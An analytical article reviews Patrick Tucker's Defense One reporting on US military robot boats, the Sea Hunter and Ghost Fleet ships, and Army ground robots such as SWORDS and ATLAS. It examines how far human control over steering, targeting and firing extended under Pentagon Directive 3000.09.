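# Patrick Tucker's reporting on robot ships and ground robots, from Sea Hunter onward

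## Patrick Tucker and the Navy's robot boats of 2014

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US defense trade publication, where he has reported since 2014 on uncrewed ships and ground vehicles, some of them armed. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs profile *Patrick Tucker*, he was previously deputy editor of The Futurist for nine years and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about a world that anticipates people's moves. That background shows in his article on the Navy's robot boats, which moves quickly from the boats to the theory of swarms and the ethics of machines that kill.

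An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails without a crew, and an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a crewless vehicle that drives on wheels or tracks. Both terms cover machines that a person steers remotely and machines that steer using their own software. Tucker's later subjects include Sea Hunter, an experimental crewless ship, and ATLAS, an Army targeting program that set off a public dispute. For each of them, readers need to know which jobs the software did and which ones people did.

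### Steering, finding targets and firing

Operating an armed robot boat involves at least three jobs: steering, picking one vessel out of the traffic as a hostile target, and deciding to fire. Software can do any one of these without the others. A boat that steers itself at speed among a dozen others may carry a gun that only a sailor can fire, and an anchored boat could in principle carry a gun that fires by itself.

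Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires any weapon from a distance. Under supervisory control, a person sets the mission and watches while the machine steers itself. Engineers and officers also describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Such descriptions make sense only when they refer to a particular task.

| Job | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
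|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The boat changes course only after a person decides | The boat picks its own course; a person watches and can take over | The boat picks its own course and nobody can correct it in time |
| Finding targets | Software flags a vessel; a person decides whether it is a target | Software marks a target; a person can cancel the choice | Software marks a target and nobody can cancel the choice in time |
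| Firing | The gun stays silent until a person gives the order | The gun fires by itself unless a person stops it | The gun fires by itself and nobody can stop it in time |

Having a person "on the loop" is mostly reassuring when a boat is steering itself. When the boat can also fire a gun, it means the gun fires unless the person objects, and how useful that veto is depends on how many seconds they have and what they can see.

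### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not use the loop phrases. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), a phrase that also appears in the 2012 text. Neither the policy nor its glossary defines which levels are appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for failing to clarify this. A commander who sends a well-understood weapon into an empty stretch of sea has arguably exercised judgment, even if nobody approves the individual shot.

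The directive's definitions are more exact. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that its operator can override still counts as autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised", which corresponds to a human on the loop for firing. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular enemy flotilla but not a type of ship. Within those limits the software may track targets, rank them and even time the shot. The two categories differ in who chooses the target, so a robot boat could open fire at a moment its own software picked and remain semi-autonomous, provided that a sailor had chosen the vessel.

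Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it must come from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will break off an attack or request instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

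Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2023 text makes a similar exception for weapons that defend crewless vessels. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A February article in Breaking Defense (2023) noted that as of 2019 no weapon had had to go through the review. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any program that did had received a waiver.

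On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to make the United States lose access to foreign bases. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that officials still read the definition as if it covered only the drone or munition, when the software that assigns the targets may be what selects them. The 90 days ran out on September 3. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the wording given above is from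 2023. The Pentagon has meanwhile been building an organization to use such weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a memo had set deadlines for the planned command.

### The James River test

Only the 2012 version existed when the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which runs the Navy's science programs, spent two weeks of August 2014 testing robot boats on the James River in Virginia. The Navy told the press about it that autumn. Tucker's October article, *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, opens with a scene from the exercise. A large ship moves down the river with 13 small boats around it. Between them, the boats carry loudspeakers, flashing lights, a .50-caliber machine gun and a microwave weapon, or "heat ray". A helicopter crew notices a boat that seems to be coming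 too close. Messages go out, and the escorts leave their stations and surround the intruder, close enough to engage it and close enough together to block its escape and its path to the ship. They flash their lights and broadcast warnings while the ship sails away.

The boats' control unit was a stack of circuit boards the size of a paperweight, which the Navy called CARACaS, for Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing. It took input from ordinary 360-degree radar and from electro-optical and infrared cameras. In *First-of-a-Kind Anti-swarm Technology Protects U.S. Navy Ships*, an article for the Navy magazine CHIPS, Sharon Anderson (2014) divides the system into perception and decision-making. The sensors give each boat a picture of the water around it, the boats merge those pictures over a low-bandwidth link, and algorithms then choose each boat's route, speed and course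 of action. The hardware cost a couple of thousand dollars per boat, and the Navy could fit it to boats it already owned. Tucker wrote that NASA had originally designed the system for the Mars Rover. Anderson says only that some components came from NASA's rover work, and describes the whole as the product of a decade of research by ONR and its partners.

Other accounts of the test make the boats look somewhat less independent than Tucker's scene does. The Office of Naval Research's press release, *The Future Is Now* (2014), describes "as many as 13" boats running under "either autonomous or remote control", so people may have steered some of them for part of the time. Tucker mentions no remote control. According to Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats*, the crewed helicopter designated the "contact of interest" that the boats went after. Tucker's scene also begins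 with the helicopter crew's suspicion, but a quick reader could think the boats had found the target themselves.

Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, the chief of naval research, told reporters that a maneuver which had required 40 people now required one. Anderson's report of the briefing suggests where the 40 came from. A small patrol craft needs three or four sailors to pilot it, so 13 craft would need at least 39. The "one" is less clear. Anderson writes that monitoring a patrol craft takes one sailor, which might mean one per boat, or 13 in all, whereas Smithsonian Magazine reported that a single person directed the whole swarm. Neither count seems to include the helicopter crew. The claim is plausible for steering, but it is little help in estimating how many people the Navy would want watching the guns in a real fight.

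Klunder also described three fail-safes. Tucker reports the outcome of only one, in which a boat that loses contact goes "dead in the water", and doesn't specify whether that means contact with the supervising sailor or the other boats. Anderson describes a triple-redundant system that shuts down any boat that isn't responding as expected, plus a kill switch. Stopping is a sensible default for a boat with a machine gun on a Virginia river. In the Strait of Hormuz, where Tucker says the boats would make safe passage cheaper, it would also let an enemy with a radio jammer halt the escort.

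Klunder expected the system to be fully operational the next year. In December 2016 ONR was still describing CARACaS as a technology under development.

### Who fires

Tucker never says in his article who would fire the machine gun, though the Navy had been explicit about it. Anderson reports that Klunder told the press there was "a human in the loop" and that a sailor would decide whether to fire. According to the Office of Naval Research release, a supervising sailor must initiate any weapons fire. Anderson also describes the human as "on the loop", but for the boats' movements rather than their weapons. If a sailor chose the target as well as giving the order to fire, the boats were semi-autonomous weapons under the directive and would not have needed senior review.

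Smithsonian Magazine linked the sailor's role to the 2012 directive, but the directive did not require a person to approve every shot. Klunder said the Navy had "every intention" of leaving the decision to sailors. This was the Navy's plan for the boats, and a later commander could plan differently under the same policy. Tucker does not mention the directive, although he quotes Paul Scharre on how cheap swarms could overwhelm an enemy's defenses. Scharre led the group that drafted the directive, according to a biographical note in his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

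The omission affects how the critics in the article read. Tucker introduces them by calling the test the clearest sign yet of missions passing to "increasingly automated—and weaponized—systems". The first critic is Noel Sharkey, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Sheffield, who had spoken to Defense One about armed aerial drones in May, before the test. He considered autonomy the last red line and pleaded with governments not to make the drones "fully autonomous". Sharkey was assuming that people still did the firing. By that standard the James River boats had not crossed the line, but they had moved closer to it, because a crew was no longer needed for steering.

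Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University in New York, objects to machines that both select targets and fire on them, which the Navy was not proposing. He argues that telling a fighter from a non-combatant takes a soldier's "wisdom, discretion and judgment", and that "death by algorithm" violates a person's right to life, dignity and due process. His precedent is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which kill without anyone making a decision at the moment they explode. Part of his objection still applies to the Navy's boats. If software labeled a boat hostile and surrounded it before the sailor had looked closely, the sailor would be deciding whether to fire on something that already looked like an enemy.

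The argument of Steven Omohundro, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, depends least on the missing fact. He expects competition for speed to push militaries toward more autonomous decisions, thinks good design can reduce the danger, and worries most about hackers or enemies taking control of the weapons. Having a sailor on the trigger does not remove that worry, because someone who captured the command link could send the sailor's order. The fail-safe Tucker describes applies when a boat loses contact, so it would not help if an attacker were sending commands over a working link.

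### The prefrontal cortex and the soccer field

In his boldest claim, Tucker wrote that the boats showed behaviors "that we associate with the presence of a humanistic pre-frontal cortex", the region at the front of the brain that people use for planning. He meant that they planned responses to changing circumstances, weighed the pros and cons of different routes, and did so "in perfect collaboration". The comparison was Tucker's own. Klunder had only called the software "far more developed than just bees".

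DSIAC's *CARACaS*, a later page from a Defense Department information center, says the 2014 boats would have reacted to a possible threat "by all swarming over like a chaotic group of kids" at their first soccer practice. The passage is unsigned and quotes no Navy official, so it is weak evidence by itself. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) lists additions since 2014 that are consistent with this description: task sharing among boats, more behaviors and tactics, and better automatic classification of vessels from images. In a demonstration in the lower Chesapeake Bay in October 2016, the boats' software chose which one would approach an unknown vessel and classify it as harmless or suspicious, while others kept patrolling and a human supervisor received updates.

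Tucker may have credited the 2014 boats with this ability because he drew on an academic paper about guarding a ship with a team of robot boats. He turned to the paper because the Navy would not disclose its methods, and he acknowledged that it was not directly related to the experiment. One of the components the paper lists is "multi-agent task allocation", the kind of ability ONR reported adding after 2014.

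The soccer comparison is somewhat unfair. Children bunch around the ball, whereas the boats on the James River kept their spacing as they closed a ring, and surrounding a vessel takes most of the boats. On the evidence, each boat could plan a route among moving neighbors, which was a real achievement in 2014. The ability to divide the work came later, and in that exercise the people in the helicopter decided that an unfamiliar vessel was worth surrounding.

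## Sea Hunter and the Ghost Fleet, 2016 to 2025

The robot boats on the James River were small and stayed close to the ship they guarded. On April 7, 2016, in Portland, Oregon, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, christened Sea Hunter, a vessel meant to leave the pier by itself and cross an ocean. It is 132 feet long and displaces about 140 tons fully fueled. DARPA had announced the program in 2010 as ACTUV, for Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel. The vessel was meant to find a quiet submarine and follow it.

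Government Executive's *Defense Christens First Robot Ghost Ship*, a reprint of Defense One's article on the christening, has no byline, but Tucker probably wrote it. In the transcript of a press call held the day before, DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016), Tucker asks how long the vessel could stay at sea, and the article includes the answer (70 days, depending on fuel). The article also repeats submarine prices and a count of Iran's fleet from Tucker (2015), which had already called the vessel a "robotic ghost ship". It compares the CARACaS control unit to a paperweight, as Tucker's 2014 article did. These similarities don't prove he wrote it, since a colleague could have used the same transcript and borrowed from Tucker's earlier work.

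### Following a submarine

Diesel-electric submarines are nearly silent and cost $200 million to $300 million each, so countries like Iran can afford them. The United States was following them with far more expensive nuclear submarines. Ellison Urban, a DARPA program manager whom Tucker quoted in 2015, wanted a cheap surface vessel that could stay out for months, find such a submarine and "just ping on it", meaning track it with sonar pulses. The 2016 article also describes two incidents that had worried the Navy. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced five miles from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, and in October 2015 another trailed the carrier Ronald Reagan off Japan and simulated a missile attack on it.

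DARPA and its contractor, Leidos, tested the software on a 42-foot stand-in before they had finished the ship. Over six weeks off Mississippi, they ran it through 100 scenarios, in which it followed a target boat at a distance of one kilometer without hitting rocks, shoals or other vessels. Tucker called this a critical test. It was critical for navigation, but it did not test whether the software could follow a submarine, because the target was a surface boat that could be detected by radar. At the time of the 2016 press call, Scott Littlefield, who by then managed the program, still had not decided whether to practice on an American nuclear submarine or one borrowed from a foreign navy.

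### Sparse supervisory control

Littlefield told reporters that the human in charge was "not joy-sticking the vessel around". DARPA called this sparse supervisory control, and its transcript describes how it would work on a typical mission. An operator at a shore station, connected by satellite, orders the ship to a point in the ocean. The software plots the route and steers around any traffic. The ship waits there until the operator sends it somewhere else to search for a submarine. If it detects one, it begins trailing it without human approval. Any change of mission requires a new order from the operator.

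According to the Defense One article, the operator "stays in the loop", but this is true only of the orders. When the ship turns to avoid a tanker, the operator at most watches, so the human is on the loop for steering. The human is also on the loop when a search becomes a pursuit. The pursuit is the more interesting case because following a foreign submarine for weeks is a military act, even if the ship is unarmed.

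The ship had three kinds of sensor for avoiding collisions. Radar did most of the detecting. The article mentions "F- and X-band" sets, but Littlefield described an X-band and an S-band radar, plus a smaller one as a spare, so the F is probably a mishearing. A receiver picked up the signals that vessels over 300 tons broadcast to identify themselves and give their position and type. Cameras were supposed to show what kind of vessel the radar had found, but they were the least finished part. DARPA was still developing software to tell a sailboat from a motor vessel, and was working with the Office of Naval Research on paired cameras that could also judge distance.

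That distinction matters because of the international collision regulations, known as COLREGS. When two vessels approach each other, the rules require one to give way and the other to hold its course. Littlefield called this mainly a question of geometry, which software handles well, though the answer also depends on whether a vessel is under sail. Other parts of the rules were harder. Ships in fog signal with bells, whistles and gongs. DARPA had shown on a separate test platform that a machine could recognize these signals, but had not yet given Sea Hunter that ability. If another captain called on the radio, the call would go over the satellite link to the remote operator, who would answer. DARPA chose this over building what Littlefield called a "Siri-like" artificial voice.

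The regulations also require a lookout by sight and hearing at all times. A reporter on the call asked whether DARPA would keep someone aboard until the ship could meet that rule. Littlefield said it would, at least for the near-term tests. A qualified operator would ride in a removable cockpit and could take manual control, like the person in the driver's seat of Google's experimental car. Breaking Defense reported this on the day of the christening, but the Defense One article left it out. *Inside the Navy’s New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship* (Dillow, 2016), published in Fortune, described a ship that could search the ocean without a crew "or even direct human intervention". The ship was designed to do this, but the tests to establish whether it could had not begun.

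### Twenty-two to one

The article's case for the ship is largely about money. It compares Sea Hunter's target price of about $20 million with $440 million for a littoral combat ship, a crewed warship that the Navy can equip to hunt submarines, clear mines or escort other vessels. The writer argued that Sea Hunter might do many of the same jobs, but did not propose replacing the crewed ships with it.

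The $20 million was a goal for ships in series production. Littlefield put the first hull at $22 million to $23 million, which lowers the ratio to about 19 or 20 to one, and said that this covered construction but not design or software. He was right that a navy pays for those once and can spread the expense over many ships, but it can be large. The Pentagon later put about $370 million over three years into a different set of robot ships, including their control software, according to Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The ratio also leaves out running costs. DARPA modeled these at $15,000 to $20,000 a day for Sea Hunter, or $1.05 million to $1.4 million for a 70-day patrol, and the article gives no equivalent figure for the crewed ship.

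A bigger problem is that the two vessels do different things. Sea Hunter could find a submarine but could not sink it. When the Navy planned a robot ship that could fight, most of the price advantage disappeared, because missile launchers and a large hull are expensive even without a crew. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) gives the Navy's cost estimates for a vessel of 1,000 to 2,000 tons with 16 to 32 missile tubes as $497.6 million for the first and about $330 million for each of the next five. In 2020, the Navy signed a $35 million contract for a medium-sized prototype closer to Sea Hunter's class.

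Part of the argument still holds. Littlefield pointed out that designers have to protect a crew if a ship carries one, and that in an all-out war the Navy could accept losing some robot ships. He also said that the Navy "just can't be everywhere at once" with crewed vessels. Twenty cheap ships may well be more useful than one expensive ship for watching large areas of sea, provided that other forces do the shooting.

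The writer also saw a cultural difference, with the Navy embracing autonomy while Air Force leaders were "allergic" to the word drone and insisted on "remotely piloted aircraft". The Air Force had told reporters that nearly 200 people supported each combat air patrol by a nominally crewless aircraft, "as though this inefficiency were an asset", the writer remarked. This is the writer's opinion, and the comparison is uneven. The Air Force was counting everyone behind an aircraft in daily use, including analysts, while the Navy had yet to test its ship at sea and had no such count. The article's main source on the Navy's enthusiasm was Matthew Klunder, the admiral from the 2014 press briefing. By 2016, as the article acknowledges, he had retired and was working for Harris, a company developing sensors for autonomous vessels.

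### Robert Work's two statements

The article does not mention weapons for Sea Hunter, but Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, raised the subject at the christening. According to MarineLink's *US Military Christens Self-piloting Ship* (2016), which carries a Reuters report, he said the military might someday arm the ship, but that humans would make any decision to use "offensive lethal force". The word "offensive" is the reporter's paraphrase and may not reflect what Work said. If Work did use it, he did not rule out defensive weapons that fire by themselves under supervision, which the Pentagon's 2012 directive already allowed on crewed ships without senior review. He was also describing an intention, as Klunder had in 2014.

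Work also told Reuters that he hoped to have "unmanned flotillas" operating in the western Pacific and the Persian Gulf within five years. DARPA handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research after open-water trials, and the Navy later acquired a refined version, Seahawk. A photograph in Task & Purpose's *Robot warships are here* shows the two ships setting out from San Diego for a Pacific Fleet exercise in April 2021, when Work's five years ran out. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy still described them as "experimentation vessels" based in San Diego.

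### A different ghost

"Ghost ship" was a journalist's nickname. Klunder, speaking to Defense One in 2016, referred to "that ghost ship, as you like to call it". Ghost Fleet Overlord was the official name of a separate program, which the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started in 2018, according to the U.S. Navy (2022). The office adapts existing technology for new military uses. Sea Hunter was a new design, whereas the first two Overlord ships, Ranger and Nomad, were commercial supply vessels of the kind that serve offshore oil rigs. Contractors added sensors and steering software and automated the machinery. In the first phase, which ended in September 2019, the contractors ran more than 600 hours of autonomy tests, including encounters with other vessels under the collision regulations (NAVSEA, *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins*, 2019).

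Most of the public record of Overlord's voyages comes from military press offices and reporters other than Tucker. The best-known figure comes from Nomad's voyage from the Gulf Coast to California, which ended in May 2021. According to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021), the ship covered 4,421 nautical miles, 98 percent of them autonomously, and went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. Sailors from Surface Development Squadron One ran the mission from an operations center ashore.

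Two percent of 4,421 nautical miles is about 88, but the Navy rounded its percentage, so the distance steered by hand could be anywhere from 66 to 111. The canal is a little over 40 nautical miles long, so it probably accounts for about half. The Navy did not say where the rest was, though harbors are the obvious guess.

The percentage measures who, or what, was steering. It doesn't show how often the sailors ashore gave the ship new orders, because a vessel following an order it received a minute ago is still in autonomous mode. It also doesn't account for difficulty. Most of the route was open ocean, where a ship can go for hours without meeting anything, and people steered the one stretch that everybody knew would be hard.

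Nomad's 98 percent is also not evidence of progress over Ranger's 97 percent on a similar voyage in the fall of 2020. Lopez (2021), in *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz*, gives Ranger's figure as a share of time, while Nomad's is a share of distance. A slow passage through locks takes many hours but covers few miles, so the same voyage would have a lower percentage if measured by time.

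Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, states that Ranger "did have a crew on board" and that this crew guided it through the canal. The Navy's announcement about Nomad does not mention a crew, but LaGrone (2021), in *Ghost Fleet Ship ‘Nomad’ Arrives in California*, calls its canal passage "manned". Nomad probably carried a crew for the ocean legs too, though no official account confirms it. Later descriptions omit the crews. Task & Purpose, summarizing the record of Ranger and a later Overlord ship, Mariner, credits them with thousands of autonomous miles "all without a sailor on deck", which cannot be right for Ranger's voyage in 2020.

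Even a crew that never steers matters, because it can make repairs. USNI News' *Pentagon ‘Ghost Fleet’ Ship Makes Record-Breaking Trip from Mobile to California* (2020) reports that the head of the Navy said Ranger had few reliability issues on the way. It is unclear who dealt with them. Members of Congress doubted that engines could run untended for weeks, and in December 2025 they made it law that a medium or large robot ship's propulsion and electrical systems must run for 720 hours without maintenance or repair before the Navy can accept the ship. That is 30 days, less than half of the 70-day mission for which DARPA designed Sea Hunter.

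### The missile from Ranger

On September 3, 2021, the Defense Department posted a short video of Ranger firing a missile. The firing probably took place in late 2020, according to *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*, Scott's article for the defense publisher Janes. In the video, a container on the rear deck opens, a four-cell launcher tilts upright, and a single SM-6 leaves it. The SM-6 is a long-range missile that can hit aircraft, other missiles and ships. The department's post praised "game-changing, cross-domain, cross-service concepts" but did not explain how the test worked.

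Scott reports that a third party supplied the targeting data, so Ranger did not find the target with its own sensors. The War Zone finds this approach attractive because small ships could spread out over great distances and fire at targets that aircraft, satellites or larger warships had detected. In Popular Science's *The US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?*, Kelsey Atherton writes that the launcher moved "at a remote signal". Atherton interprets the test as a check on the links through which people command the ship, and treats it as an open question when a human would approve a target or decline to attack.

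Most likely, a person somewhere else chose the target and gave the order, and Ranger served as a floating launch pad. The weapon would then have been under remote control, regardless of how the ship was being steered, which would be consistent with what Work had said in 2016. But the department never named the person or described the order, so the video is evidence that the launcher works on a robot ship, but weak evidence about human control. A ship used this way also needs a working communications link when it fires, and an enemy would try to jam that link.

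### Defiant

The Strategic Capabilities Office transferred Nomad and Ranger to the Navy in March 2022, after they had covered 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode. Both ships still had a bridge, doors and walkways for people. DARPA had meanwhile begun a program called No Manning Required Ship to find out what a vessel would look like without them. It christened the resulting ship, USX-1 Defiant, in Everett, Washington, on August 11, 2025. DARPA said the ship would "never accommodate a human aboard" (Seapower, *DARPA Christens Unmanned Ship Aimed at Revolutionizing Naval Capability*, 2025).

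Defiant is 180 feet long and displaces 529,000 pounds, or about 240 metric tons. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA christens USX-1 Defiant autonomous ship ahead of at-sea demonstrations*, DARPA designed it to survive 30-foot waves and operate by itself for up to a year. The year is a design goal, and a demanding one given the doubts about 30 days of operation. Defiant has no bunks, bridge or removable cockpit, which makes it much harder for unreported help from a crew to improve a test result. The design also removes the safeguard Littlefield relied on in 2016, a person aboard who could take the controls. People can still supervise the ship remotely, as they did with Nomad. Task & Purpose notes that the deck might hold missile launchers.

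The Navy was slower to remove crews from its ships. In July 2025 it asked companies for designs for its next robot ships, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, and its wish list included quarters for eight people for up to 14 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress barred the Navy in December from ordering the first batch until the Navy certified that the ships would have no human support systems.

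The James River boats of 2014 stopped if they lost contact. Under the same wish list, the new ships should instead "safely continue the mission" if they lose touch with their control station, and should avoid collisions even when they cannot use radar or radio. That makes sense for a ship facing an enemy with jammers. The Navy put the requirement under maneuvering, and the document has no rule for what an armed ship may do with its missiles while nobody can reach it.

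## Army ground robots and the ATLAS targeting program, 2014 to 2025

A ship that loses contact with its operator in mid-ocean can often hold its course for hours without meeting anything, while a ground robot may be a few feet from a wall or a friendly soldier. In March 2014, five months before the James River test, Tucker wrote about the difficulty of working on land in *3 Things That Have to Happen Before Robot Soldiers Hit the Battlefield*. DARPA was running a contest for humanoid disaster-relief robots, and people had begun to talk about Terminator-style soldiers, which Tucker thought were a long way off. His main source was Chris Jones of iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers use to handle explosives and look around corners.

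Tucker argued that armed drones like the Predator were a poor guide to what would happen on the ground. Keeping an aircraft up is easier than crossing a debris-strewn field or a bombed-out building, and mishaps matter more when the machine carries live ammunition. Jones added that targeting was also harder for ground robots because their surroundings are more random. Both men thought robots would have to work with much less direct control before they were useful in a fight. The autonomy iRobot had added so far was modest. If a PackBot lost contact, it could back up along its own path until it picked up the operator's signal again. The James River boats stopped when they lost contact, but a robot deep inside a building has good reason to retreat to the last place where the radio worked.

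Cost was another barrier, and Tucker expected civilian humanoids to come first and bring prices down. The military also had to start talking about arming ground robots. It had bought more than 5,000 PackBots, but Jones said there had been "no focused, near-term dialogue" about putting guns on them. Jones was describing only iRobot's own dealings with the military, and stressed that iRobot was not a weapons company.

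Five years later, in Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, Tucker reused the remark to show that armed ground robots had been "anathema" to the military in 2014. He also wrote that the military had abandoned research on them for years, which is an overstatement. In *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson recalls a 2010 demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which an armed robot built with Marine Corps money fired in a mock village. But Magnuson agrees that several years later neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a formal program to buy such robots, and that people rarely discussed them in public.

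### The robots behind the sandbags

One reason for the silence was SWORDS, a tracked robot with a light machine gun. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier steered the robot from a terminal up to half a mile away. It fired only when that soldier identified a target on video and pressed a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

Tucker has written about SWORDS at least twice. His August 2016 article, *Iraq Is Preparing an Armed Robot to Fight ISIS*, described a car-sized Iraqi machine with a machine gun and a rocket launcher. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit, reposted, he wrote that the American SWORDS robots had left the battlefield without firing a shot. In the 2019 article, he blamed the program's end on a robot that had started to act "unpredictably" and swing its gun about "chaotically".

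Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programs, described the moving gun at a robotics conference in 2008. According to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, he said the turret had moved without a command and, although the gun had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". The SWORDS robots were still in Iraq at the time, but Army leaders did not trust them on patrol, so soldiers used them as fixed guns behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. Fahey later wrote in an email that SWORDS was "still deployed", according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*.

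Foster-Miller's spokesperson said the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before its safety certification. She attributed one to a loose wire and another to a broken solder joint. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backward down a hill. Her list is specific, though a manufacturer has an interest in playing down faults. Magnuson's later column also places the trouble before deployment, at a demonstration for senior officers. The accounts differ on which part moved at that stage, with Fahey mentioning the turret and the column mentioning the chassis.

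Tucker was right that distrust ended SWORDS. The Army authorized 80 more and never fielded them. But these accounts contradict the claim that the Army pulled the first three off the battlefield, at least as of 2008. The word "unpredictably" is also misleading in an article about artificial intelligence, because readers may think the software made bad decisions, whereas the manufacturer blamed wiring, solder and a motor. Fahey had warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. Even without one, about a decade passed before the military brought some armed ground robots into training exercises in 2017, by Tucker's account.

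### "Acquire, identify, and engage"

In February 2019 the Army invited companies to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, to discuss the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. (It is unrelated to the humanoid robot of the same name in the 2014 contest.) According to Inside Defense, a trade news service, the Army wanted to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* quotes another phrase from the announcement, "autonomous target acquisition technology".

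On February 26 the news site Quartz published *The US Army wants to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, predicted that the "current ban on full lethal autonomy" would disappear "as soon as it's politically convenient". Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, was much calmer. He compared ATLAS to a car's blind-spot monitor and said it would give a gunner more time to decide. He pointed out that fractions of a second matter when two tanks can see each other.

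Tucker reported on March 1 that the reaction seemed to have "spooked" the Army, which was revising its request to emphasize the existing policy on human control and drafting talking points to match. One Army official told him the Army was not "putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". Another said the office of the defense secretary had "suggested" the changes. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that within hours of the original posting, the head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center feared a "firestorm" of bad press.

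The Army then added a paragraph to the notice. It said that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice did not change policy, and that officials would check all uses of machine learning against the department's "legal and ethical standards". According to Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder*, the Army left all of the original wording in place, including the three verbs and the demand for speed. The headline on Tucker's article said the military was changing the program, but his text more accurately described a change to the request.

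The Army also changed the name, replacing "Automated" with "Aided" by the time it showed ATLAS to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October 2020 (C4ISRNET, *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence*, 2020). The speed goal was the same. In an Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) describes crews engaging three targets in the time they would normally need for one. The 2019 notice had left unclear who would engage the targets, but in the video the crew does.

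### What the gunner would still do

Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), published a few days after Tucker's article, has the fullest explanation of the verbs, given by the Army's engineers. ATLAS was an aid for the crew of an armored vehicle, "an extra soldier in the tank", so the term "robo-tank" in Defense One's headline was wrong. The photograph above the Defense One article showed a different machine, a crewless transport that the Marine Corps used.

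Software would do much of the target acquisition by comparing data from several sensors, possibly on several vehicles, and giving the crew a list of "objects of interest". The crew would keep searching with their own eyes and could add objects to the list, delete them or turn ATLAS off.

Don Reago, who directed the Army's night vision laboratory, said ATLAS might help identify targets by reporting a person who appeared to be carrying a weapon, but a soldier would have to decide whether that person was hostile. To engage a target, a soldier would choose an object from the list, and ATLAS would swing the gun toward it. The gunner would then look through the sights, make the final decision and press a palm switch. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said the firing pin could not reach the weapon unless someone pressed the switch.

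A soldier therefore judged whether a target was hostile and controlled the firing, and the machine's part in "engage" was to aim. As the engineers described it, ATLAS would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because a soldier chose each target, and it would not need senior review.

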